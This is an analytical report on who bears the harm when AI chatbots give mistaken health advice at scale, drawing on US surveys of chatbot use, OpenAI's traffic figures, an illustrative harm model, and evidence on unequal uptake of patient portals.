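# Who bears the errors when AI assistants give health advice at population scale

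## How an assistant's error becomes harm, and what it means to bear it

AI assistants are chatbots that members of the public can question in ordinary language. Some are general, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some carry a health brand. People ask them what a lab result means, whether two medicines mix, or whether a pain can wait until Monday. The answer arrives in seconds, often free, with no clinician in between. Some answers are wrong, and some leave out something important. Does the resulting harm fall mostly, or at least disproportionately, on people with low health literacy, limited English or poor access to clinicians? That depends partly on the quality of the answers, but also on what happens between a bad answer and an injury.

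OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. It also reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users do so each week, which is a little over 200 million people. The launch text for the company's ChatGPT Health feature, reposted by Age in Place Tech, gives a weekly figure of over 230 million, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) gives more than 300 million. Some of that rise may come from wording, since the first figure covers "healthcare", the second "health and wellness" and the third "health-related questions". Still, the January daily figure is probably too low by now. All of these figures are OpenAI's counts of its own traffic, and they leave out every other assistant. OpenAI also reports that weekly users have grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries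 that rank low on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, schooling and life expectancy.

At this scale, even a small error rate affects many people. If 40 million people each got one answer a day, and one answer in a thousand could injure someone who followed it (an invented rate), 40,000 people a day would receive such an answer.

### The three groups

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information to make decisions. The official US definition, quoted in *Predicted Health Literacy Disparities Between Immigrant and US-Born Racial/Ethnic Minorities*, includes decisions on behalf of other people. The share of people with low health literacy depends heavily on the cutoff. The main US test dates from 2003. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) sorted adults into four levels, Below Basic, Basic, Intermediate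 and Proficient, and found 53% at Intermediate. *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models* (Will, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the usual figure for low health literacy, 36% of adults, which combines the bottom two levels. *Predicted Health Literacy Disparities* instead gives 88% of adults "limited" health literacy, which is roughly the share below Proficient.

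The 2003 test is old, and newer figures measure slightly different things. *Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information* cites a 2023 survey of adult skills in which 28% of US adults scored at or below the first level, up from 19% in 2017, but that survey covers general literacy rather than health literacy. Vogeley and colleagues, as reported by HealthDay (2026), found low health literacy in 13.2% and marginal health literacy in 19.3% of 942 middle-aged primary care patients in Chicago. All of those patients had a clinician, so the rate in the wider population could well be higher. A bit over a third of adults seems a fair working figure, though the true share could easily be higher or lower.

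Limited English proficiency means speaking, reading or writing English less than very well in a country whose health system works in English. Batalova (2026), in *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States*, counts 28.9 million such people in 2024, about 9% of the 321.7 million residents aged five and over, and 81% of them are immigrants. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) gives a slightly earlier count of 27.6 million, or 8.7%. Batalova's count is based on how well people report *speaking* English, so it may miss some who speak it very well but have trouble reading or writing it, as they must to type questions to an assistant. Medical records are a worse source. According to *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes*, they often list only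 the patient's primary language, if they cover proficiency at all, which groups fluent bilinguals with people who need an interpreter.

Poor access means being unable to reach a clinician in time because of cost, distance, insurance, waiting times or language. No single statistic covers all of these, but insurance is the easiest to count. In *Health Insurance Coverage*, Cohen and Briones (2026) estimate that 28.0 million people, or 8.3%, were uninsured in 2025. Insured people can lack access too. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (2026) reports that in the same year's national survey, 7.5% did not take medication as prescribed in order to save money, and 5.4% went without mental health care they needed because of its cost. The number of uninsured people will probably grow. According to Fortune (2026), the health research nonprofit KFF estimates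 that about 5 million fewer people will enroll in the government's subsidized insurance marketplaces in 2026 than in 2025, though some of them will find other coverage. Fortune also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that changes to Medicaid, the public program for low-income Americans, could add 10 million uninsured people over a decade.

Low health literacy is also common outside the United States. In Denmark, which has universal public health care, *Associations of health literacy with socioeconomic position* surveyed 8,455 adults by questionnaire and classified 692 (8%) as having inadequate health literacy and 2,616 (31%) as having problematic health literacy. Language matters there too, as non-ethnic Danes reported lower health literacy than ethnic Danes. *Health literacy in Korea* reports that about six in ten South Korean adults had adequate health literacy in the first national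 assessment. Both surveys asked people to rate their own abilities, whereas the American figure of 36% comes from a test, so the similarity of the results may be coincidence.

The three groups overlap a lot, but they are not identical. The link between language and access is the best documented. *Differences in Telemedicine, Emergency Department, and Hospital Utilization Among Nonelderly Adults* uses national survey data from mid-2020 to the end of 2021 to show that adults under 65 with limited English were more likely to be uninsured or on public insurance, and more likely to have no usual place of care. Although most adults with limited English have insurance, 31% do not, compared with 10% of English-proficient people, according to KFF figures in HealthPayerIntelligence.

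The evidence for health literacy and language is weaker. *The Relationship Between Refugee Health Status and Language, Literacy, and Time Spent* reports a very high correlation of 0.77 between health literacy and English proficiency, but in a sample of about 136 refugees. Some of the correlation may come from the measurement, because people who read English badly tend to do badly on a health literacy test in English, regardless of their health literacy in their own language. Health literacy is also correlated with income and education. Fleary and Ettienne (2019), in *Social Disparities in Health Literacy in the United States*, attribute about 37% of the disparities in US health literacy to education and about 30% to income. Among 498 mostly low-income smokers in *Health Literacy and Tobacco Use*, 13.0% of those with low health literacy had insurance through an employer, compared with 26.5%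 of the rest. None of these studies reports how many people are in all three groups.

### From question to harm

The expected harm from assistant errors for one member of a group, over a year, is a product of five terms:

*burden per person = Q × E × A × U × S*

Q is the number of health questions the person asks. E is the chance that an answer contains a harmful error, A is the chance that the person then acts on it, U is the chance that nobody corrects it in time, and S is the severity of the resulting harm. Each chance is conditional on the step before. For example, A is how often people follow *harmful* answers, which could differ from how often they follow answers in general, since an absurd error is easier to spot than a plausible one.

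A harmful error is an answer that could injure someone who follows it, through what it says or what it leaves out, and plenty of inaccuracies don't qualify. Will and colleagues had three assistants rewrite 60 patient leaflets in simpler language in 2024 and found four inaccurate rewrites out of 180. In one, "mitral valve stenosis" (a narrowed heart valve) became "a sticky valve", which is poor cardiology but unlikely to hurt anyone. In another, stroke patients who should first practice moving around the bathroom with their therapist ended up with advice to practice with their "helper". That patient could fall. The most important kind of harmful error is probably under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the condition needs. (Over-triage is the reverse. It mostly costs money and time, and an uninsured person pays more of both.)

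A recent lawsuit alleges every step in the chain from error to harm. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a user who, they allege, cut back her epilepsy medication on ChatGPT's advice. If their account is right, she received a dangerous answer and followed it, nobody intervened in time, and she died. A doctor had prescribed the drug, so having a clinician doesn't by itself reduce U to zero. We can't infer from a single case how often this happens, or to whom.

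Groups can differ at every step. E can depend on what a person pays. In July 2026, OpenAI gave paying users its strongest health model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while free users had GPT-5.5 Instant. Access to care affects U most directly. Will and colleagues note that many people without a health care provider look for health information only online, which leaves no professional to catch a mistake. People with limited English may see a clinician and still not get the correction, because they may be unable to explain their symptoms or follow discharge instructions, as the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights describes.

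Timing matters for U as well. According to OpenAI's January report, seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weak evidence that closed clinics drive people to ChatGPT, since 15 of the day's 24 hours, or about 63%, fall outside that window anyway. But the timing still matters for correction, whatever the reason for it, because most of these answers arrive when the doctor's office is closed.

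An assistant's error can also hurt someone other than the person who asked. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about somebody else's health care, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A daughter with a degree and fluent English may be asking on behalf of a father who has neither. Her wording shapes the answer, but he takes the pills, so a count of harm by user would record any harm to him under her education and language group.

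Multiplying averages gives the right total only if the terms vary independently within a group. Suppose two groups each ask ten questions per person a year, with an average error rate of 2%. In one group, the errors are spread evenly across questions. In the other, they all fall on the one question in ten that is urgent, where the error rate is 20%. Both groups get 0.2 errors per person per year, so the average error rate alone can hide most of the difference in harm.

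### Burden per person and share of harm

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Groups A and B ask the same number of questions, but B gets slightly worse answers. Harm is equally severe in both groups, so the result is a count of harmful events.

| | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions per person per year | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Chance of a harmful error | 2% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
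| Chance of acting on it | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance that nobody corrects it in time | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Harmful events per person per year | 0.040 | 0.086 | 2.2 |

B's burden per person is about 2.2 times A's, because modest disadvantages multiply (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.16). An auditor who compared only the answers would find that B's error rate is 1.2 times A's and might consider the gap small. Lowering B's error rate to A's 2% would reduce the burden ratio only to 1.8, while giving B the same chance of correction as A would reduce it to about 1.4. If B's members asked five questions a year instead of ten, their burden would fall to 0.043, nearly the same as A's. However, a group that rarely uses assistants gets little benefit from them, even though it also bears little harm.

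Now let B be 20% of users. Out of 1,000 people, the 200 in B suffer about 17 harmful events a year and the 800 in A suffer 32, so B's share of the harm is about 35%. The harm falls *disproportionately* on B, since a fifth of the users bear over a third of it, but not *mostly* on B, since A still bears about 65%. People easily confuse these two claims, which need different evidence. The first depends only on each group's rate of harm per person, while the second also depends on the groups' sizes.

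A group that makes up a fraction *p* of users bears more than half the harm only if its burden per person is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times everyone else's. For a 20% group, that factor is 4. If the three real groups use assistants in proportion to their numbers, which is a large assumption, people with limited English (9%) would need a burden per person about 10 times everyone else's, and the uninsured (8.3%) about 11 times. Neither group alone, then, almost certainly bears most of the harm unless the gaps along the chain are enormous. For people with low health literacy (36%), the factor is about 1.8, which is less than the gap in the invented example.

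Together, the three groups would make up about 36% of the population if they overlapped completely and about 53% if they didn't overlap at all. These figures mix counts of adults with counts of all ages and use lack of insurance as a proxy for poor access. At the upper end, the three groups would bear most of the harm even if their burden per person were no higher than anyone else's. So a claim that harm falls mostly on "vulnerable users" can be true simply because the group is defined broadly, and in that case it isn't evidence of unfairness.

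### Harm compared with what?

The discussion so far covers gross harm, the injuries that follow from an assistant's errors. Whether a group is worse off for having assistants also depends on what its members would otherwise have done. The same error rate can leave someone who skipped a doctor's visit worse off and someone who had no doctor to visit better off. Suppose that good answers prevent 0.03 harmful events per person per year in invented group A and 0.10 in group B, because B's members would otherwise have had no advice. A then has a net harm of 0.01 events per person per year, while B has a net benefit of about 0.014, even though errors cause more than twice as much harm in B. But if B's members used to call a free nurse line and now ask a chatbot instead, the assistant could prevent almost no harm, and B's net harm could be close to the full 0.086.

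OpenAI's January report describes a case in which ChatGPT helped prevent harm. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, asked it about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family had attributed this to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, the mother went to hospital, and she has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. Because OpenAI chose this case and the epilepsy case comes from a lawsuit, neither helps much in estimating how often assistants prevent or cause harm.

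## Who asks assistants about their health

The harm to each group depends first on Q, the number of health questions its members ask, because an assistant can only hurt people who get its advice, whether directly or through someone else. Almost all the evidence on Q comes from American surveys. They suggest that uninsured people use assistants for health more than insured people do, while people with less education and lower incomes use them somewhat less. There is no good figure for people with limited English.

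### How many people ask

Estimates of how many US adults ask AI about their health depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults, 22% said they get health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*). In a West Health–Gallup poll from late 2025, about a quarter had consulted AI about health in the previous 30 days (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*). KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, and 32% had used AI for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. In a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as working out the cause of symptoms or understanding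 lab results (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

These four results are reasonably consistent, but a fifth fits less well. In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults how often they use "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or chatbots" to find health information and advice. Of these, 7% said every day, 13% at least once a week, 9% at least once a month and 31% occasionally. KFF's headline figure is the 29% who do so at least monthly, but only 41% said "never", so 59% use AI for health at least occasionally. That is hard to reconcile with the 34% from June, and even harder to reconcile with another Pew result, from *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), that only 49% of adults have used a chatbot for anything. Some of KFF's respondents probably had other "AI tools" in mind, such as the summaries that now appear above search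 results. The same ambiguity may explain why, in OpenAI's own survey, three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health in the past three months.

The share using AI for health at least monthly rose by about 70% in two years, from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest recent increases were among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users. Findings about who uses assistants, especially about their age, could therefore go out of date quickly.

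The share of people who use assistants also differs from Q. Suppose KFF's daily users ask on 365 days a year, its weekly users on 52, its monthly users on 12 and its occasional users on 4 (the last number is a guess). The 7% who ask every day would then account for about three quarters of all the days on which anyone asks. Some of them surely exaggerate, but a group with few users could still ask a lot of questions if those users ask often. But the limited evidence suggests that frequent use follows the same patterns as use in general. In the October survey, 6% of adults with a high school education or less got health information from chatbots "often" or "extremely often", compared with 9% of those with a postgraduate degree. The figure was 11% for the uninsured and 7% for the insured.

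### Use by insurance, education and income

The two Pew surveys give the most detailed breakdown. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, because the October question was about how often people get health information from chatbots and the June question was about specific reasons. A dash means the published breakdown doesn't cover that group.

| Group | Use at least sometimes, October 2025 (Pasquini and colleagues) | Ever use for any of eight reasons, June 2026 (Pew Research Center) |
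|---|---|---|
| All adults | 22% | 34% |
| High school or less | 19% | 23% |
| Some college | 20% | 34% |
| College graduates | 23% (29% with a postgraduate degree) | 44% |
| Lower income | – | 28% |
| Middle income | – | 33% |
| Upper income | – | 48% |
| Insured | 21% | – |
| Uninsured | 32% | – |
| White | 17% | 29% |
| Black | 29% | 35% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 39% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 40% | 56% |
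| Aged 18 to 29 | 32% | 44% |
| Aged 65 and older | 10% | 17% |

The uninsured are about one and a half times as likely as the insured to get health information from chatbots, a gap of 11 percentage points. Pasquini and colleagues found that the difference remained after they accounted for age, income and other factors. Their sample included 445 uninsured adults, with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, small enough to make the gap convincing.

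KFF's March poll is weaker evidence of the same pattern. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, an analysis by a Texas policy nonprofit, gives the poll's overall figures as 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults. According to KFF (2026), 1,161 of the 1,343 respondents had insurance, which leaves only about 180 without it, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 8 or 9 points, about the size of the difference itself. The difference also comes from mental health use. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, but found no difference by insurance in its use for physical health. If that holds up, the uninsured are more exposed to bad advice about depression or panic attacks, but not necessarily about chest pain. Pew asked about "health information" in general, so its results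 can't show whether the difference is limited to mental health.

KFF (2026) describes its May poll inconsistently on income and education. The summary says AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more advanced education. The fuller account says use varies less than it does for social media, with about three in ten people using AI for health at least monthly across income and education groups. Presumably the gap is small, and the summary emphasizes it while the fuller account rounds it away. The June Pew survey found a large gap. College graduates were almost twice as likely as people with a high school education or less to use chatbots for health, and the gap between upper and lower income groups was similar. Neither survey supports the idea that disadvantaged people in general are the main users.

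Uninsured people can use assistants more while low-income people use them less, even though many people are both. People with higher incomes and more education use chatbots more for everything, which raises their use for health too. Among people with similar incomes, those without insurance have more reason to ask a chatbot. Insurance is also a crude measure of access. In a separate survey of 25,873 adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 8% were uninsured, but 28% had skipped or postponed needed care in the past year because of its cost, and 18% had tried to get care and couldn't find a provider with appointments available. Most people with poor access are therefore in the "insured" row of the table. If poor access leads people to use assistants more, comparing the uninsured with everyone else understates the effect.

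None of these surveys breaks down use by health literacy. Education is the nearest substitute, and though imperfect, it can refine the earlier arithmetic, in which people with low health literacy (36% of adults) would bear most of the harm if their burden per person were about 1.8 times everyone else's. In KFF's May sample, 35% of adults had a high school education or less. If 23% of them use chatbots for health and 34% of all adults do, then about 40% of everyone else does, so the less educated group is only 0.58 times as likely to use them. If people with low health literacy behave similarly, the harm per user would have to be about 3 times as high as for other users (1.8 ÷ 0.58) before they bore most of the total. The adjustment lowers the threshold for the uninsured, who needed a burden per person about 11 times everyone else's. Because they are 1.5 times as likely to be users, their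 harm per user would still have to be about 7 times as high. Both calculations assume that users in each group ask equally many questions.

### Why they ask

Income affects people's reasons for using assistants more clearly than it affects how many use them. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said that wanting quick or immediate information or support was a major reason for turning to AI. This was the most common reason, followed by wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable looking things up privately (36%) and getting test results before being able to discuss them with a provider (28%). Cost was a major reason for 19%, and not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment was one for 18%.

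Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason and a quarter gave the lack of a regular provider. The 19% who gave cost among all users includes these people, so it understates the contrast with higher-income users. If lower-income users make up a third of all users, as they do of the whole sample, cost was a major reason for only about 13% of the others. Having no regular provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and older. Because young adults also tend to have lower incomes and less insurance, it's hard to tell from these percentages whether age, income or insurance matters most.

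These groups are a fairly small share of all adults. If 19% of the 32% of adults who use AI for health do so largely because of cost, that is about 6% of all adults. Among low-income adults, the share might be around 10%, if about three in ten use AI for health. Most people who ask about physical health still see a clinician afterwards (58% in the same poll). But errors are less likely to be corrected in time for people who ask because they can't afford a doctor, so they can bear more than their share of the harm even if they ask no more questions than average.

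Other surveys give higher figures for cost because they ask about it differently. In June, 22% of all adults, or about 65% of chatbot health users, told Pew Research Center that getting health information at little or no cost was one of their reasons. That includes people who could pay but prefer free information. In the West Health–Gallup poll, about 3 in 10 recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, though they may have been able to afford one. KFF asked about being unable to afford a provider, which comes closest to measuring poor access, so its 19% is the best of these figures to use here.

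Some of the reasons have nothing to do with money. In the Gallup poll, about 4 in 10 recent users wanted help outside normal business hours, and roughly 2 in 10 didn't have time to make an appointment. Swenson and Sanders spoke to Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks. She uses ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for an appointment. She had recently seen an endocrinologist, so she has some access to doctors, but the assistant's answer could be the only one she gets while deciding whether to go.

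### Free and paid assistants

Income might also affect which assistant people use. As of July 2026, OpenAI reserved its strongest health model for paying users. People who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor probably don't pay for a subscription either. The KFF and Pew reports break down health use by income but not by subscription, so they don't show how many low-income users rely on free versions, though most probably do.

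However, most better-off users probably don't pay either, which limits the effect. Suppose that 95% of low-income users and 75% of high-income users have the free version, and that it makes twice as many harmful errors as the paid one. (All three numbers are invented.) Low-income users would then get only about 11% more harmful errors on average (1.95 ÷ 1.75). Paid access would produce a large difference between income groups only if a large share of better-off users subscribed and the paid version made far fewer harmful errors. An 11% difference is still worth keeping in mind, but it's smaller than the differences KFF found in people's reasons for asking.

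### Messages from hospital deserts

Company records count actual messages, so they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to say in a survey. In its January report, OpenAI counted health messages from "hospital deserts", defined as places more than a 30-minute drive from a general medical or general children's hospital. ChatGPT received an average of more than 580,000 such messages a week over four weeks in late 2025. OpenAI doesn't give the national total for comparison, but it can be worked out from the state figures.

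OpenAI gives two figures for each state, a count of messages from the state's deserts and a percentage. It describes the percentage as the state's share of all desert messages in the country, with Wyoming first at 4.15%. That can't be right, because Wyoming's 3,308 messages are only 0.6% of the total count, and the percentages for all the states add up to about 46% rather than 100%. The percentages do make sense as the share of each state's own health messages that come from its deserts. On that reading, dividing the count by the percentage gives the state's total number of health messages, which for Wyoming is 3,308 ÷ 0.0415, or about 80,000.

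| State | Messages from deserts | OpenAI's percentage | Implied total health messages | Share of all desert messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 3,308 | 4.15% | 80,000 | 0.6% |
| Oregon | 54,660 | 3.40% | 1.6 million | 9.8% |
| Texas | 43,337 | 0.34% | 12.7 million | 7.8% |
| California | 31,974 | 0.16% | 20.0 million | 5.8% |
| 48 states together | 555,034 | 0.44% (calculated) | 125 million | 100% |

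So people in deserts send about 0.44% of health messages, or 1 in 225. This calculation leaves out Connecticut and New Jersey, whose percentages are zero or round to zero, and including them would lower the share slightly. Rounding in the published percentages adds some error, but far too little to raise the share to 1%.

The time period is also unclear. OpenAI labels the counts as coming from a "sample month", but they add up to about 555,000, close to its *weekly* figure of 580,000. If they do cover a month, the weekly average from deserts would be about 139,000, and the headline weekly figure would be about four times too high. More likely, the label is wrong and the counts cover a week. A monthly total of 125 million would mean only about 31 million US health messages a week, but OpenAI later estimated that in October 2026 there were more than 40 million a week about *other people's*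 care alone. Growth during 2026 could explain some of that difference, so this isn't conclusive. The 0.44% is the same either way, as long as the counts and percentages cover the same period.

People in hospital deserts probably send fewer health messages per person than everyone else. They send 0.44% of the messages, but they probably make up a larger share of the population, perhaps several times larger. OpenAI doesn't say how many people live in deserts, but it does say that about one in five Americans live in rural areas. If just one in 45 of those people lived more than 30 minutes from a hospital, deserts would hold 0.44% of the population. The state totals are weak evidence of the same pattern. Wyoming, with a bit under 600,000 residents, sent about 0.14 health messages per resident, while California, with about 39 million, sent about 0.5.

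Age may explain some of the lower use in remote places, because rural populations are older and older people use chatbots much less. Part of the gap could also be a measurement error. If OpenAI located users by their internet addresses, it may have placed some rural users in the nearest city and so undercounted use in the deserts. Some people far from hospitals do ask ChatGPT about their health, but the analysis doesn't show that distance from a hospital makes people ask more, and if anything those farther away seem to ask less.

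### People the surveys miss

The biggest gap in the survey evidence is data on people with limited English. KFF and Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so someone who speaks only Vietnamese or Haitian Creole couldn't take part. KFF conducted only 75 interviews in Spanish in its March poll (5.6% of the sample) and 73 in May (2.9%), while people with limited English are about 9% of the population. The published results break use down by race and ethnicity but not by language of interview, and an estimate for Spanish speakers based on 75 interviews would have a margin of error of at least 11 points.

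Race and ethnicity are poor substitutes for language. Asian adults have the highest rate of use in both Pew surveys, but those figures represent only English speakers, so they leave out Asian adults with limited English. Hispanic adults also have above-average use, but many of them speak fluent English. Pasquini and colleagues weighted their sample to match the population on traits including years lived in the US and whether Hispanic and Asian adults were born there. This gives more weight to recent immigrants who completed the survey, but it doesn't show how immigrants who couldn't read it behave. We can't tell from these surveys whether people with limited English use assistants more than average, perhaps because a chatbot can answer in their language when the local clinic can't, or less, perhaps because many of them are older or have less schooling.

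In the March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year, more than twice the 32% who had used AI. KFF notes that many search engines now include AI-generated summaries in their results, so people may get health information from AI without looking for it. Those who read the summaries can be harmed by the same kinds of error as people who ask an assistant. Groups that avoid chatbots may therefore be more exposed to AI errors than their survey answers suggest.

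The surveys also record the person who asks, who may not be the patient. KFF's March figures are for people who sought advice about *their* physical or mental health, so someone who asks only about a parent might well say no. All of these surveys cover only adults, so they miss a 15-year-old who looks up a grandmother's prescription because nobody else at home reads English. If relatives with better English or more schooling do much of the asking, people with limited English and low health literacy could be getting more advice from assistants than surveys of users show.

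There is much less evidence from outside the United States. OpenAI says its user numbers have grown fastest in countries low on the Human Development Index, but that covers all uses of ChatGPT, and fast growth from a small base can involve few people. The case of Ayrin Santoso's mother in Indonesia, from OpenAI's January report, shows one way advice can reach a lower-income country. After ChatGPT's warning, the mother measured her blood pressure, which confirmed the danger. While she was in hospital, ChatGPT helped turn advice on prevention into a routine for monitoring at home, and an Indonesian doctor confirmed the guidance. A count by location would record all of this as American use. One family can't show how common this is, and this family had advantages that many lack, including a relative abroad with time to help, a blood pressure monitor and a hospital within reach.

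## Who gained and who was left out with patient portals and telehealth

Researchers have studied patient portals and telehealth for much longer than AI assistants, often using hospital records that list each patient's preferred language. A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients can read their test results and doctors' notes, book appointments, renew prescriptions and write to their clinicians. Telehealth here means appointments by video or telephone. People who already had good access to care were the most likely to take up portals, although both technologies could help people who struggle to reach a clinic. Much of the gap between these groups arose before anyone had to understand a test result.

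### Getting into a portal

Almost every American hospital now has a patient portal, but patients have been slower to use them. *Patient Engagement Capabilities Among Hospitals* (ASTP, 2025), from the federal office for health information technology, reports that in 2024, 99% of hospitals let patients view their health information online and 92% let them message a provider. *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) reports that 77% of adults had been offered online access by a clinician or insurer. It found that 65% of adults had been offered access and had logged in during the past year, up from 25% in 2014.

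Richwine doesn't break the 2024 figures down by education, income, race or language, so the best national comparisons come from 2022. Maini, Gilotra and Sadigh (2025), in *Patient Factors Associated With the Use of Online Portal Health Information*, analyzed that year's survey answers from 5,958 adults. The table shows raw gaps between groups and adjusted gaps, which compare people who are alike on the other characteristics in the model. All figures are percentage points, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

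| Comparison | Offered a portal, raw gap | Offered, adjusted | Used a portal, raw gap | Used, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates over others | 17.2 | 7.1 | 25.9 | 6.9 |
| Income of $50,000 or more over less | 18.3 | 7.2 | 24.1 | 5.2* |
| Insured over uninsured | 24.2 | 10.6 | 24.5 | −0.7* |
| Non-Hispanic over Hispanic | 15.1 | 6.9 | 15.1 | 2.7* |
| Metropolitan over other areas | 1.7* | 1.3* | 9.6 | 6.9 |

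The raw gaps are a better guide to who goes without a portal than the adjusted gaps in the last column, where insurance appears to have no effect on use. The model for use also holds constant whether anyone offered the patient a portal or encouraged them to use it. Missing offers are probably the main way that lacking insurance keeps people out, so this adjustment removes most of the effect. The same applies to health literacy, which the survey measured with one question about confidence in filling out medical forms. Confident people were 16.8 points more likely to use a portal, but the adjusted gap was 4.2 points and not statistically significant.

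Portal offers also differ by race and ethnicity. *Progress and Persistent Disparities in Patient Access to Electronic Health Information* (Richwine, 2023) used the same 2022 survey but included only people who had seen a clinician in the past year. In this group, 81% of White, 73% of Black and 62% of Hispanic patients said a clinician had offered them portal access, and 70%, 60% and 57%, respectively, had used a portal. Among patients who had an offer, use did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, and Richwine concluded that lack of opportunity probably explains the gaps.

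Differences in who was offered portal access could explain more of the gap in use for Hispanic patients than for Black patients. Overall, 81% of people with an offer logged in, compared with about 24% of people without one, a figure inferred from the survey's totals. If that 57-point difference held for each group, the 19-point gap in offers between White and Hispanic patients would produce a gap of about 11 points in use, out of the actual 13. The 8-point gap in offers between White and Black patients would produce only about 5 points out of 10. Encouragement could account for some of the rest, since 77% of White patients reported it but only 66% of Black patients did.

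Language affects both whether patients are offered a portal account and whether they activate it. *Disparities in Patient Portal Activation and Usage* reports that at one large children's hospital, 47.1% of Spanish-speaking patients were never offered an account, compared with 36.2% of English speakers. 37.9% of Spanish speakers and 50.6% of English speakers had activated one. By these figures, about 72% of Spanish speakers who were offered an account activated it, compared with about 79% of English speakers. Missing offers thus account for somewhat more than half of the gap in activation.

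People who are offered a portal may still be unable to read its login page. Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Language Barriers and Access to Hospital Patient Portals in the US*, checked the portals of 511 hospitals in counties with many limited-English residents. Of these, 29.4% had login pages only in English and 59.7% only in English and Spanish, while 4.7% offered the most common local language other than those two. Hospitals in counties with a higher share of limited-English residents were no more likely to offer a second language. These figures may overstate access because the study checked only login pages, and a portal with a Spanish login page could still show test results and notes in English.

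The most recent large figures on enrollment come from Washington, DC. In *Patient Portal Activation Disparities by Ward, Census Tract, and Zip Code*, Streicher (2026) examined the records of 72,417 neurology patients seen at two hospitals between 2021 and early 2026. At least one login was recorded for 76.1% of White, 57.0% of Black and 55.0% of Hispanic patients. The share who had logged in ranged from 48% to 82% across the city's eight wards and was higher where more residents had a degree (a correlation of 0.95). A correlation between eight averages is weak evidence about individual patients, and neighborhood didn't explain the racial gap. Within individual wards, at least 85% of White patients and at most 64% of Black patients had logged in. The gap persisted among patients seen since 2024.

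Health literacy predicts who signs up for a patient portal or first logs in more reliably than it predicts portal use in general. *Associations of Health Literacy and eHealth Literacy With Patient Portal Access* (Haessner, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies. All five that tested sign-up or first login found lower rates among people with lower health literacy. For portal use in general, five studies found lower use among this group and three found the opposite. The review counts only the direction of each result, so a trivial difference has the same weight as a large one.

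*Disparities in Patient Portal Use Among Adults With Chronic Conditions* (Yoon, Hur and colleagues, 2024) tracked how often 536 Chicago patients, all of whom had used a portal, logged in. In 2019, those with adequate health literacy logged in on about 10.5 more days a year than those with limited health literacy. The gap grew to 18.9 days in 2020 and was 16.3 in 2022, while gaps by age and sex faded. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the pandemic made the health literacy gap worse. This is clearly true of 2020, but by 2022 everyone was logging in about 1.6 times as often as in 2019, and the gap had grown by about the same factor, so in relative terms it was roughly back to its 2019 level.

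### Reading a result and writing to a doctor

Test results are the most used part of patient portals, and US rules now require their prompt release, often before a doctor has looked at them. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of what happens after release. In one study of more than 44,000 cancer patients, 58% of Asian, 51% of White and 33% of Black patients viewed their released lab results. In another, which covered over 829,000 outpatient results from 2024, patients opened 69.4% before the ordering clinician did.

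Many portal users then misread what they see. In the 2022 national survey, about 90% of users said the information was easy to understand, with little difference by race or ethnicity. But in one of Lustria and colleagues' studies, only 51% of 1,817 American adults shown a standard results table recognized that a hemoglobin A1c (a blood sugar measure) of 8.4% was outside the normal range, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question. In another study, some participants assumed that high HDL cholesterol was bad, although higher levels usually go with a lower risk of heart disease. Similar self-ratings across racial and ethnic groups are therefore poor evidence that the groups understand their results equally well.

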